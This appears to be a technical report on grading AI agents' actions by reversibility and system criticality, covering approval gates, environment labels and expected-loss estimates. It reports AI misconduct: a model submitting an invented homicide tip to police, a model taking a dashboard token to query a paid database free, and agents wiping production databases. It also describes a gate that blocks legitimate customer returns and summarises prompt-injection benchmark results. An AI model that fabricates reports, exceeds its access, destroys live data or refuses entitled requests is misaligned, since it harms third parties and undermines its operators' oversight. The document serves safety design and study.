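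Waghmare and Sufi compared this translation with their own registry, which lists classes for 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. They could verify hints for 481 of the tools, and for 118 of those, about a quarter, the hints and the registry gave different classes. The hints gave the higher class for 85 tools and the lower for 33. Under a policy that requires human approval for anything in R2 or above, using the hints instead of the registry would add approval requests for 41 tools and remove them for 20. Ten tools rated R4 in the registry had hints that described them as read-only. Waghmare and Sufi do not claim that the registry is right in every case.

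Hints are also set per tool rather than per call, so `delete_record` carries the same hints whether it acts on staging or on live orders. A server may list different tools for different credentials, so its maker could offer separate staging and production tools, each with its own hints. The Model Context Protocol project has set up a group to consider, among other things, whether clients should evaluate some hints when a tool is used. For now, the operator has to supply the information about the target environment.

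### How far to trust the registry

The registry rates 333 tools R0, 31 R1, 18 R2, 39 R3 and 115 R4. Waghmare and Sufi drafted it with AI assistance and still call the ratings drafts. In the only human check so far, Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148, leaving two Stripe payment tools undecided for lack of evidence. Sufi's rating matched the registry's for 75 tools, was higher for 67 and lower for six.

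The 51% match rate makes the disagreement look larger than it is, because the sample included every R1 and R2 tool but only about a tenth of the R0 tools, and the disagreement is concentrated in the middle classes.

| Registry class | Tools rated | Sufi agreed |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 |
| R2 | 16 | 5 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 |

If each class were weighted by its share of the registry, the match rate would be about 74%. Neither figure measures accuracy. Sufi, a co-author, approved in batches the ratings that an AI system had proposed for 139 of the tools. Some of the proposals were wrong. One rated a browser search tool R0, overlooking an option that writes a file. Waghmare and Sufi say they have not carried out the independent three-person review they had planned.

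The R1 row is the most worrying because R1 lets an agent make changes without asking. Sufi moved 30 of the 31 R1 tools to higher classes, 15 of them to R2 and the rest above it. Some of the difference comes from assumptions about who performs the recovery and whether an outsider might be watching, which only a system's operator can settle. A team could reasonably start from the registry's R0 and R4 labels, but it should not accept an R1 label until it has carried out the restore on its own system.

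Waghmare and Sufi ran 738 checks of whether the software assigned the class its rules prescribe, and it passed them all. The checks show that the software applies its rules consistently, but not whether the rules are correct, because they derived the expected answers from the same rules.

### How often the classes would interrupt an agent

An approval gate built on the classes is useful only if it catches harmful actions without pausing every action. Waghmare and Sufi estimated how well such gates would do this from 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. The runs came from the benchmarks AgentDojo, which tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, and τ²-bench, which tests customer service agents. The material contained planted instructions in 949 runs, and the other 1,209 had no attack. Waghmare and Sufi worked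 out which calls each of several policies would have paused for approval.

The main policy requires asking about every action graded R2 or above and adds a session guard. Once the agent has read any data, the guard treats any call that could send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list.

| Policy | Requests in ordinary runs | Requests in attacked runs | Attack actions caught, of 29 |
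|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about severe actions only | 1,087 | 234 | 9 |
| Ask about every write | 1,895 | 744 | 18 |
| Classes with session guard | 1,904 | 765 | 29 |
| Classes with session guard and capture | 1,903 | 751 | 29 |
| Classes with web visits treated as plain reading | 1,891 | 688 | 18 |

The classes did not reduce interruptions. In ordinary runs they produced nine more requests than the much simpler policy of asking about every write, and both policies averaged about 1.57 requests per run. Of the 770 ordinary runs in which the agent succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request. This is probably because writes in these benchmarks are mostly bookings, payments and messages, very few of which are restorable. A coding agent that mostly edits files with saved histories might be interrupted much less often, but nobody has yet measured that.

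The guard caught all 29 attack actions, while asking about every write caught only 18. All 11 extra catches came from treating a web visit as a way of sending data out. That is a sensible precaution, since a web address can carry information to whoever runs the site, but it has little to do with whether an action can be undone. The 29 actions also exclude 18 of the 47 runs in which attacks succeeded, because Waghmare and Sufi could not tie the success in those runs to a particular call.

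Saving private copies of files made almost no difference. Of 59 recorded additions to files, 15 met the conditions for saving a copy, and only one of those was in an ordinary run. All 15 files were recoverable in simulation.

A replay cannot show what would have happened after a pause, because a refusal might have changed everything that followed. It also cannot show whether people would have given the right answers. Waghmare and Sufi therefore do not claim that their system reduces harm in live use.

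### Counting the reversible tools

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, use reversibility to measure how easily an agent can adapt when a user changes a request halfway through. They sort actions into four classes: idempotent (I), reversible (R), compensable (K) and irreversible (X). By "idempotent" they mean that an action leaves the outside world unchanged, which is narrower than the MCP hint and corresponds to R0. The reversibility ratio of a task T is the share of its available tools that fall into the first two classes:

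ρ(T) = |{a ∈ A_T : class(a) ∈ {I, R}}| / |A_T|

A_T is the set of tools available for the task. If the shop agent has eight tools and only the refund tool and the email tool are in neither I nor R, the ratio is 6/8, or 0.75.

The ratio is useful because an operator can calculate it before the agent starts. Suppose the user revises the request after the agent has taken an action that conflicts with the new version. The agent can undo a reversible action and has to compensate for a compensable one, but if the action was irreversible, the agent cannot fully satisfy the revised request. Zhai and colleagues point out that a better model or planner does not remove these consequences once the agent has acted. Changing the tools can, for example by adding a way to cancel an order.

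The ratio is a weak limit on deployment because it counts an agent's tools, not how often the agent uses them. The shop agent's ratio stays at 0.75 whether the agent sends no emails or a thousand. Zhai and colleagues infer that a run of n actions will contain, on average, at least (1 − ρ)n actions with unavoidable costs. That holds only if the agent uses its compensable and irreversible tools at least in proportion to their number, and an agent that mostly reads files will not. The ratio also gives a cheap refund and a permanent deletion the same weight. When setting limits on an agent, it is safer to use the worst class among its available actions than an average.

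Zhai and colleagues have better evidence for a related use of the classes. In 1,008 runs with DeepSeek-V3, they changed the user's request to contradict a compensable action the agent had already taken. One method went back only as far as the earliest conflicting action, and another undid everything and started again. Another model rated the quality of the results at 3.07 out of 5 for the first method and 3.17 for the second, a difference within the margin of error. The first method discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps per run, and the second discarded 11.41. The tools were simulated and already labeled with their classes, so the experiment assumes correct labeling, which is the hard part in practice.

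The two schemes classify email differently. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction, while Waghmare and Sufi class it as irreversible. A correction from the shop may well make up for a wrong delivery date, but it doesn't help a customer whose address went to a stranger. Whether a correction helps depends on the email's content, which the agent may have got wrong, so R4 is the safer grade to assign in advance.

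### Searching for an inverse

A third approach works out a way back for each proposed call. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, built a gate that looks for a sequence of actions to reverse what the agent is about to do, and blocks the call if it finds none that is good enough. A person first describes each tool that can change something by one or more of five relations:

| Relation | Score of the step |
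|---|---|
| Another tool exactly reverses it | w |
| It can be reversed while a stated condition holds | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool compensates for it, at a loss | w × (1 − loss) |
| It uses up something irreplaceable | 0 |
| It has an effect outside the system | 0 |

The weight w, between 0 and 1, expresses the person's confidence in the description. The gate reads the current state of the database, assembles a candidate sequence π of reversing steps u, and gives the whole sequence the score of its weakest step:

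φ(π) = min {φ(u) : u ∈ π}

A call goes ahead if the score is at least 0.80. With a weight of 0.95, for example, a compensation that loses 10% scores 0.855 and passes, while one that loses 20% scores 0.76 and fails. Unlike the MCP hints, this method can represent compensation, and its scores depend on the current state, so the same command can score differently at different times. But the gate never runs the reversing sequence, so the score is only as accurate as the descriptions it is based on.

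Kang and colleagues tested the gate on τ²-bench with six small and mid-sized models in three customer service settings (airline, retail and telecom). They measured average reward, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects whether the agent completed the task correctly. The gate raised it in eight of the 18 combinations of model and setting. In the airline setting, the gate raised the reward of the four weaker models by 0.11 to 0.18 and lowered that of the two stronger ones by 0.07 and 0.12. In retail, it lowered the reward of five models, by as much as 0.24.

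The airline gains may have nothing to do with finding inverses. Kang and colleagues reran one model with a version of the gate that accepted only exact inverses. The airline tools have none, so this version blocked nearly every change the agent proposed. It still raised the reward by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full gate. Almost any way of blocking changes seems to help a weak agent that makes many wrong ones, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that the gate does better than refusing changes indiscriminately.

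The 1,745 blocked calls help explain the retail losses. The gate blocked 910 because it found no acceptable reversing sequence, 833 because it found an outside effect, and two because it reached its search limit. With one model, it blocked the return of delivered goods 150 times. Customers are often entitled to return goods, so refusing a return because it is hard to reverse fails the customer and may not prevent any harm. Nobody labelled the blocked calls as harmful or harmless, so the number of justified refusals is unknown.

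A low score is a better reason to ask a person than to refuse. Kang and colleagues built a version that asks the user to confirm, but they withheld its results because their archived records conflicted. This version looks for words such as "yes" and "proceed" in the user's last few messages. They had not validated this method, and it could mistake agreement about something else for consent.

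## Grading what depends on each system

A reversibility grade shows whether anyone can undo a mistake, but not how much harm it does. If the shop agent deletes a scratch file with no backup from its container and then emails one customer's address to another, nobody can undo either action, but only the email harms anyone. A team therefore also needs to grade each system's criticality, as organisations did long before they had AI agents.

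### Impact levels and recovery objectives

US federal agencies use a 2004 standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*, usually called FIPS 199. It covers three ways security can fail. Someone may disclose information without authority (a loss of confidentiality), someone may wrongly change or destroy it (a loss of integrity), or people may be unable to get at it or use it (a loss of availability). An agency rates each one low if it expects limited harm to its operations, its assets or individuals, moderate if it expects serious harm, and high if it expects severe or catastrophic harm.

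The highest of the three ratings becomes the rating of the whole system s:

level(s) = max {confidentiality(s), integrity(s), availability(s)}

The shop's ratings might look like this.

| Target | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Low | Low | Low |
| Staging database | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Live order database | Moderate | High | High |
| Payment account | Moderate | High | High |
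| Customer email | Moderate | High | Low |

The single rating suits an agency deciding how well to protect a system, but it is too coarse for deciding what an AI agent may do there. The staging database is rated moderate overall because it holds real customers' addresses, even though the team can rebuild it in an hour. The team should keep the three ratings separate and use the ones that an action threatens. A deletion threatens integrity and availability, while a call that reads or sends data threatens confidentiality.

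NIST's definitions also mention only one organisation, the one doing the rating. This matters little when an agency rates its own computers, but an AI agent can change systems that belong to others, so its operator should count those owners' losses too.

A second way to grade a system is by how much downtime and data loss the organisation can tolerate. The organisation decides how long each of its activities could stop before the damage became unacceptable, which is the maximum tolerable downtime. It then sets a recovery time objective, the longest that restoring the system may take, and a recovery point objective, the longest period of recent data it is prepared to lose. NIST's guide to contingency planning relates the three measures and links the analysis behind them to the FIPS 199 levels.

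If the shop could survive four hours without its order database, it might set a recovery time objective of three hours. Its hourly backups would support a recovery point objective of one hour at best. The shop can't be confident of meeting either objective until someone has practised the restore. Railway restored PocketOS's data within 30 minutes of the companies making contact, but Crane reported the recovery two days after the deletion. Recovery time runs from the start of the disruption, so two days is the more useful figure for planning.

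### What an error costs on each target

A mistake in the shop agent's container affects only the team, which loses any unsaved work and the time it takes to start a new container. Saving changes to the code repository often keeps the lost work to a few minutes' worth. An agent stuck in a loop can also run up charges for computing time, but a spending limit set with the provider stops this even if nobody is watching.

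Several people share the staging database, so an agent that damages it also interrupts colleagues working on other tasks. If five people are testing when the agent drops a table, and reloading it takes an hour, they lose five hours of work between them, plus any test data they entered that day. Giving each task its own copy of the database confines the damage to that task. Customers aren't affected unless staging is still connected to an outside system, as the shop's staging server was through its live mail key.

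Errors in a live database can harm people who never chose to use an agent. After the PocketOS deletion, the people waiting at rental counters were two steps removed from whoever set up the agent. The loss grows while the system is down. Backups limit how much data disappears, practised restores limit how long the outage lasts, and a delay before deletion, such as Railway's 48 hours, can prevent the loss if someone notices in time. These precautions work less well against errors that go unnoticed. If the agent puts the wrong price on one order in fifty, hourly backups soon contain the wrong prices too, and restoring a clean copy would erase every order placed since it was made.

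When an agent makes a mistake with the payment account, who loses money depends on which way the payment went. If the agent refunds the wrong customer, the shop is out of pocket unless the customer agrees to return the money. If it charges the wrong customer, that customer is out of pocket until a refund arrives. TinyFish, a vendor, argues in its newsletter that a measure of how much freedom an agent has is a poor guide to who absorbs an error, which depends more on counterparties, clearing systems and the available means of repair. For example, a shop can usually cancel a card payment cheaply before it settles, but afterwards it has to issue a refund, and recovering a transfer that has reached another bank may depend on the recipient's cooperation. Banks and card networks set these time limits, and the shop can't extend them.

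The shop can, however, cap the agent's total refunds per day. If the payment system limits the agent to $200 in refunds a day, and someone reviews the refunds each evening, the shop can lose at most $200 before a person finds out. A cap on each refund is not enough, since an agent limited to $50 per refund could issue a thousand of them.

A mistaken message has almost no effect on the sender at first, but the recipient has to read it and may believe it and act on it. Delayed sending gives the sender a chance to stop it. Gmail can hold a message for up to 30 seconds, which is long enough for a person who spots a mistake on pressing the button, but hardly long enough for a team to notice what its agent has done. A hold of 15 minutes and a limit on messages per hour would probably let the shop stop most of a thousand outdated order confirmations, though it probably wouldn't notice a single wrong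 name in time. The agent can withdraw a waiting message completely, so the hold makes an irreversible action restorable for those 15 minutes.

### The false police tip

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic disclosed this on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The fullest account is Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's report, police statements and other news coverage.

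In an automated test, the model had to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page concerned an unsolved homicide and had a form for sending tips to the police. Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving personal data and making destructive submissions, but they did not prohibit sending forms in general. The model wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and claimed to recall someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the site had not described a suspect. It sent the form without giving a name or contact details.

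The model arguably broke none of its instructions. A tip adds a record without destroying anything, so a ban on destructive submissions doesn't clearly cover it, just as MCP's destructive hint doesn't flag sending an email. Whoever wrote the list of prohibitions apparently hadn't considered that an agent might tell a stranger something false. A list of permitted actions, such as reading pages and following links, would have ruled out submitting the form even if nobody had foreseen a police tip line.

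The police knew nothing of the tip until Anthropic told them. They found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never been sent on for investigation. Nothing Anthropic did limited the harm. A more convincing tip might have used up detectives' time or drawn suspicion onto someone who lived on that street.

Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. It notified the police on 7 October according to news reports, or 8 October according to its own report. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". It found no sign of a breach, but said this did not make it less serious that an AI system had passed off invented information as a witness's. In a statement carried by Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the department reminded technology companies that unsolved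 cases "involve real victims, grieving families" and called on them to keep their systems from submitting false information to law enforcement.

Anthropic judged that this and the other cases in its report had "minimal real-world impact", and thought the model had been producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone. Both judgements may be right, but neither is a good guide to how critical the tip line is. That depends on what a false entry could lead to, which a police department is better placed to judge than a company whose model came across the page at random.

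Another case in the report is hard to grade because a query, which normally counts as having no effect, cost a state agency money. During a statistics project, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from the agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

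### How often agents take irreversible actions

The largest relevant count comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which used Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls sampled from customers' agents on Anthropic's public API. Only 0.8% of the calls, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer. About 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way.

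Irreversible tools are much more common than irreversible actions. About 21% of the tools in Waghmare and Sufi's registry are in R4, the irreversible class. The two sources define irreversibility differently, but the gap suggests that most agent calls are harmless. If the shop agent made 2,000 calls a month and matched Anthropic's average, about 16 of them would be irreversible, few enough for one person to review easily.

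However, the shop agent might be far from that average. Anthropic sampled calls rather than deployments, so an agent that edits files hundreds of times in a task counts for much more than one that sends a single message. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering. An agent that answers customers all day would probably have a much higher share of irreversible actions.

Claude also had to classify each call from its immediate context, and could not distinguish production actions from tests. For instance, Anthropic could not tell whether the financial trades in its sample took place. Some of the 8,000 actions may therefore have had no real effect, and the number that reached live systems is unknown.

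The figure for human involvement is probably too high. Anthropic checked Claude's classifications by hand and found that its reports of no human involvement were nearly always right, but that it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. Human involvement also fell as tasks became more complex, from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex.

Some agents in the sample appeared to be working on live systems. One group of calls deployed fixes to production web applications, and Claude's ratings for that group averaged 3.6 out of 10 for risk and 4.8 for autonomy. Anthropic collected the data in late 2025 and early 2026 and expected riskier and more independent uses to become more common. It also warned that its averages could hide the riskiest deployments.

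### Combining the two grades

Existing rules tend to consider only one property of an action. According to TinyFish, Australia's government standard for AI agents calls for intervention around irreversible actions, while the software company GitLab bases its rules on whether a call reads, writes or deletes. Neither approach distinguishes a scratch file from a customer list. A team could combine reversibility with criticality as follows.

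| Reversibility | Low criticality | Moderate criticality | High criticality |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Act freely | Act and log | Act and log |
| R1, restorable | Act freely | Act and log | Ask first |
| R2, compensable | Act and log | Ask first | Ask first |
| R3, hard to recover | Act and log | Ask first | Never |
| R4, irreversible | Act and log | Ask first | Never |

"Act and log" means the agent proceeds and leaves a record that a person will read. "Ask first" means the agent cannot act until it gets approval. "Never" means the agent cannot take the action even with approval, so only a person can do it.

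Even a perfectly restorable change needs approval on a highly critical system, because restoring the data does not bring back the sales the shop missed in the meantime. The rules for R3 and R4 are the same because the agent cannot repair the damage itself in either case. Waghmare and Sufi would have an agent ask before every action in those two classes. The table is more lenient in a container, where asking permission to delete a worthless file would only teach people to approve without reading. It is stricter on highly critical systems, because a person can approve a disastrous command by mistake. For instance, a prompt to delete a storage volume may identify it only by a string of letters and digits.

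To grade a call, the team starts from the system's rating and lowers it only if something outside the agent limits how much damage the call can do. A refund cap counts, as does a credential that can delete one customer's records but not the whole table, but an instruction to be careful doesn't. An ungraded system counts as high. Under that rule, the police tip would have been an irreversible action on an ungraded system, so the answer would have been "never".

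Assuming again that the shop agent has write access to every target, some of its calls would come out like this.

| Call | Reversibility | Criticality | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete an unsaved scratch file in the container | R4 | Low | Act and log |
| Delete a customer's rows in staging | R2 | Low | Act and log |
| Read a live order | R0 | Moderate | Act and log |
| Delete one customer's rows from the live database | R3 | Moderate | Ask first |
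| Delete the whole live order table | R3 | High | Never |
| Refund $30, within a daily cap of $200 | R3 | Low | Act and log |
| Refund any amount, with no cap | R3 | High | Never |
| Email one customer | R4 | Moderate | Ask first |
| Email every customer | R4 | High | Never |

The cap determines whether the agent can issue a refund alone or not at all. For email, a limit of one recipient per message does not justify the moderate rating by itself, because the agent could still send a thousand messages. The shop would also have to limit the number of messages per hour.

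Some would object that the table still requires approval too often. The case against approving every action is strong for the upper left of the table but weak for the lower right. Anthropic argues that requiring people to approve every action creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer. In Claude Code, its coding product, new users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they were watching it and stepping in when necessary. Watching and interrupting works well for file edits, which a programmer can inspect and reverse. It works badly for sending an email or deleting a volume, because the harm may be done before anyone interrupts, as with the deletion at PocketOS, which took nine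 seconds.

### The shop agent's expected loss

A permission table doesn't show how much money is at stake. For that, the team can multiply the number of calls n by the chance p that a call is a destructive error and by the average cost c of such an error:

L = n × p × c

Suppose the shop agent makes 2,000 calls a month, and one call in 10,000 is a destructive error. It will make one such error every five months on average. An error in staging costs $50 for an hour of a programmer's time. An error in production costs $8,000, including $6,000 in lost sales and $2,000 for staff to restore the database and reconstruct the missing orders.

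| All calls go to | Errors a month | Cost of each | Expected loss a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staging | 0.2 | $50 | $10 |
| Production | 0.2 | $8,000 | $1,600 |

The same agent's expected loss is 160 times as high in production as in staging. To bring its expected loss in production down to $10, the team would need a model that made one destructive error in 1.6 million calls. Moving most of the work to staging is easier. If 1,900 of the calls went to staging and only the 100 that needed live data went to production, the expected loss would be $9.50 in staging plus $80 in production. The total, $89.50, is 94% less than if every call ran in production, with no improvement in the agent.

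The team can count the calls and estimate the costs, but it mostly has to guess the error rate. Published rates often come from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's testing of Claude Mythos Preview, lists destructive behaviour in 18–25% of coding tests for that model and 40–48% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic wrote the beginning of the model's output in those tests, so the rates don't apply to ordinary work. Anthropic's monitoring found that the model circumvented restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 completions. That figure is closer to ordinary use, but it leaves out destructive errors that don't circumvent any restrictions.

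### What the average hides

Two shops can have the same average cost per production error, $8,000, and the same expected loss, $1,600 a month, even though only the second could be ruined by a single call. In the first, every error costs about $8,000. In the second, 99 errors in 100 cost $3,000, and the other destroys the backups as well and costs $503,000.

The second shop would probably not discover this from experience. It has 2.4 production errors a year, so it would suffer the large loss about once in 42 years. Until then it would lose about $600 a month on average, and its owner might reasonably conclude that the agent costs less than half of what it really does. If the shop has $200,000 in reserve, the large loss would put it out of business.

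The calculation also assumes that each error does separate damage, but an agent may repeat one wrong decision in every case it handles. If it misreads a refund rule, it may misapply the rule to every customer who asks that week. A human clerk could make the same mistake but would handle far fewer customers before a colleague noticed. Two agents running the same model are also likely to share the mistake, so having one check the other may help less than the team expects.

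The team should therefore record the largest plausible loss alongside the average, and try to reduce that largest loss directly. In the second shop, storing the backups where the agent's credentials don't work would turn the $503,000 error into another $3,000 one. The expected loss would fall from $1,600 a month to $600. Halving the agent's error rate would only cut it to $800, and the shop could still suffer the same ruinous loss.

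## Labelling environments and checking the label before acting

A permission table works only if whatever enforces it can identify the system each call will reach. The address of a live database may differ from that of its staging copy by only a few characters, and the same commands work on both. Software teams therefore give resources environment labels, which are machine-readable marks, such as tags or key prefixes, that record which environment a resource belongs to. A label has no effect until something reads it, so a team also needs an identity check, which tests before each action that the connected system is the intended one. In July 2026, an agent erased a live database with a command that did not include this check.

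### The Prisma deletion of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, a developer's personal project lost all 22 tables of its live database, which was hosted by Supabase. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was repairing the database's structure on its own, with production access the developer had granted. It ran the command `prisma migrate diff`, and the tables disappeared. The developer wrote on Reddit that this happened within ten minutes of trying Claude Code, but later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

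Prisma is a toolkit that programs use to query a database and change its structure. Each change is a migration, a file of commands that run in order. The `diff` command compares two versions of a structure. If one version exists only as a series of migrations, Prisma runs the whole series in a second, disposable database, called the shadow database, to see what structure results. Prisma wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking, according to *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, an article on Prisma's own site (Madden, 2026). Prisma usually creates the shadow database itself, but hosts often don't allow this, so their customers have to supply an address, and the agent supplied the production database's address.

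The only label was the name of the field. Prisma treated any database whose address was in that field as disposable, and nothing checked whether it was. The command's name also suggests that it only reads, so a team that graded its tools by name would probably have put it in R0, the class for actions with no effect.

People make the same mistake without an agent. On Railway's support forum, in *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, azarapersi describes running the command by hand with a production address, which left no tables in a database that had been healthy minutes before. In *Production PostgreSQL data wiped*, yousefnijim reports that a team made the same error and that Prisma apparently dropped and recreated all 37 of its production tables. In *Production Postgres tables missing after Prisma shadow DB command*, bushmasterhtps describes a command that took its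 address from a variable called `DATABASE_URL`, a name that doesn't identify the environment. Prisma's documentation warned customers not to use their main database's address for the shadow database, but the command ran anyway.

### Marks that inform and marks that restrict

The most common environment label is a cloud tag, a name and value such as `environment=prod` that a customer attaches to a server, database or other resource. *Tagging Amazon RDS resources*, a guide to Amazon's managed databases, explains that AWS treats tags as strings of characters with no meaning. An agent with permission to delete databases can therefore delete one tagged `environment=prod` as easily as any other. The tag restricts access only once an administrator writes a policy that refers to it, such as one that lets only database administrators modify production databases.

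Google Cloud customers can attach both "labels" and "tags" to a resource, and the two are easy to confuse because each consists of a name and a value. But a policy allowing or denying access can refer only to tags, according to Google Cloud's *Tags overview*. A team that labels every live resource `environment: production` can sort its bill by environment, but it can't use the label to keep an agent out. Google Cloud's *Tags and conditional access* lists separating development, staging and production as a common use of tags.

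Other labels describe running programs. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for the logs and measurements that programs produce. Its *Deployment* defines an attribute, `deployment.environment.name`, with four standard values: development, test, staging and production. The attribute is only informational, and OpenTelemetry recommends but does not require it. The standard also treats the staging and production copies of a program as the same service. An agent that looks up a faulty service by name in the monitoring system could therefore read about a fault in staging and repair production, unless it also reads the environment attribute.

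Kubernetes, a system that runs containers on a group of machines called a cluster, can divide one cluster into namespaces. Kubernetes' *Namespaces* explains that a resource's name has to be unique only within its namespace. A database called `orders-db` can exist in both the staging and the production namespace, so a command sent to the wrong namespace may still match a database there. Machines and persistent storage volumes belong to the whole cluster, not to any namespace. An administrator can limit a credential to one namespace, but a credential for the whole cluster works in all of them.

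*Organizing Your AWS Environment Using Multiple Accounts* (AWS, 2025) describes an account as an isolation boundary and recommends using several. AWS allows no access between accounts by default, so a staging credential does not work in the production account unless someone permits it. This protection doesn't depend on anyone remembering to tag a new database. It fails if one laptop holds credentials for both accounts, which an inventory of what the agent can reach should reveal.

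Payment keys can combine a label with a restriction. At the payment company Stripe, secret and restricted test keys begin with `sk_test_` and `rk_test_`, and the live versions begin with `sk_live_` and `rk_live_`. According to Stripe's *API keys*, objects in one mode are not accessible to the other, so a test key can't refund a real payment. Stripe's *Sandboxes* adds that card networks do not process sandbox payments. Unlike a tag, which can be edited to make a live database look like a test one, a live key's prefix can't be edited without making the key invalid. The prefix covers only payments, so a staging server with a Stripe test key may still hold a live mail key, as the shop's did.

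These marks also differ in where an agent would come across them.

| Mark | Effect on access | Where an agent would find it |
|---|---|---|
| AWS tag | None until a policy refers to it | AWS's management tools |
| Google Cloud label | None | Google Cloud's management tools |
| Google Cloud tag | None until a policy refers to it | Google Cloud's management tools |
| OpenTelemetry attribute | None | Logs and measurements |
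| Kubernetes namespace | None until an access rule refers to it | The command or its default settings |
| Separate AWS account | Blocks other accounts by default | The account number |
| Stripe key prefix | Each key works in one mode only | The key itself |

### How labels fail

Some resources can't be labelled. *Best Practices for Tagging AWS Resources* (AWS, 2026) notes that not all services and resource types support tags, and Microsoft's *Use tags to organize your Azure resources and management hierarchy* lists the same limitation for Azure. Azure resources also don't inherit the tags of the group that contains them, so a team can tag a group `Environment = Production` and leave every database inside it unlabelled. Google Cloud passes a tag down to everything below the resource it is attached to, so a team that uses both platforms could easily expect the wrong behaviour from one of them.

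Software that checks for an environment label will miss it if the spelling is not the one it expects. AWS advises customers to settle on one format, such as `environment:prod`, and not to label some resources `env:production`. AWS tag names and values are also case-sensitive, so a rule that protects everything tagged `environment=prod` does not protect a database tagged `Environment=prod`, even though a person would read the two tags as the same. OpenTelemetry has renamed its attribute, which used to be `deployment.environment`, so software that looks only for the new name will find nothing in a program that still reports the old one.

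Administrators can make labels compulsory. Google Cloud can block the creation of certain types of resource if they lack the required tags. In a Microsoft tutorial scenario, every resource must have an `Env` tag. The name of the resource's group determines the tag's value, and nobody may override it. Such rules prevent missing labels but don't check whether a label is correct. Under the tutorial's rule, misnaming one group would mislabel every resource in it.

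A correct label can also become wrong later. When a team swaps its live and staging servers, as some do at every release, it has to swap their tags as well. AWS caches the tags it uses in access decisions, so a change can take several minutes to take effect. During that time, a policy may still treat the new live server as staging. Google Cloud warns that if someone deletes a tag and later creates another with the same name but a different meaning, an old access rule that refers to the name will apply to the new tag. Rules that use the tag's permanent identifier avoid this.

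Stale labels are more dangerous when software acts on them automatically. According to Prisma (2026), its hosting service deletes a preview environment, including its database, after 48 hours without a code change, but never deletes a production branch. This is sensible for test systems, but a small company that began serving customers from a preview branch could lose its live database after two days without a code change, unless someone had exempted the branch.

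Copying a resource may copy its label. When a customer restores an Amazon database from a snapshot in the same account without specifying new tags, AWS gives it the tags the original had when the snapshot was made. A staging database restored from a production snapshot therefore has a production tag. This error is inconvenient but safe, because an agent that obeys the tag will leave the copy alone. The opposite error can occur if a team builds a new shop in a database tagged `staging`, takes a snapshot, then opens the shop to customers and changes the tag to `prod`. If the team later restores the database from that snapshot, the live shop will run on a database tagged `staging`. A database restored from a snapshot that was copied to another account gets none of the original's tags. AWS recommends specifying new tags at every restore.

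An agent may be able to change a label. Azure's Tag Contributor role lets its holder tag any resource, even one the holder can't otherwise access. If access depends on tags, an agent with such a role could give itself access to a production database by relabelling it, perhaps while tidying up inconsistent tags. AWS recommends protecting tags that control access so that people can modify them only under specified conditions.

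A correct label doesn't help if the agent can't see it. Cloud tags appear in the provider's management tools, but an agent that connects directly to a database with an address and password sees the tables and their contents, which may be the same in a staging copy. Madden describes another agent that dropped 87 tables after someone asked it to change one field. The project's settings file pointed at production, and nothing in the tool "knew or checked".

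### Showing the agent more

Whether a better interface would prevent such mistakes is partly an experimental question. Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, distinguishes a tool that an agent can call correctly from one that gives the agent enough information to decide what to do next. Wang's main example is an action whose reply gets lost, so that the agent sees only a timeout and can't tell whether the action took effect. If the action is a card payment, for instance, the agent sees the same message whether or not the charge went through:

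O(charged) = O(not charged)

When an agent cannot tell whether a charge went through, trying again may charge the customer twice, and giving up may leave the order unpaid. A more capable model might guess better, but no model can guarantee the right choice when both cases look identical. The same is true of environments. An agent told to delete every customer in a test database should stop if it is connected to the live one, but it cannot reliably do so if the two databases look the same from its side of the connection.

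An interface can resolve this by showing the agent which case it is in, or by making one action safe in both cases. For the payment, it could report whether the charge went through, or attach an order number to the request so that repeating it has no further effect.

Wang tested several such improvements by running the same tasks through different interfaces, keeping the model, starting data and fault the same within each comparison. The table shows pooled results for Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol.

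| Fault | What the better interface provided | Change, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reply was lost after the action took effect | Protection against repeating the action | 56.9 fewer duplicate effects | 37.5 to 76.4 |
| Data or permissions changed before the action | Conditions that the action had to meet | 50.0 fewer unsafe changes | 30.6 to 68.1 |
| The tool misreported the result | A way to check the actual result | 27.8 fewer wrong final claims | 18.1 to 37.5 |
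| The connection was interrupted | A way to resume the same call | 100 more recoveries | 100 to 100 |
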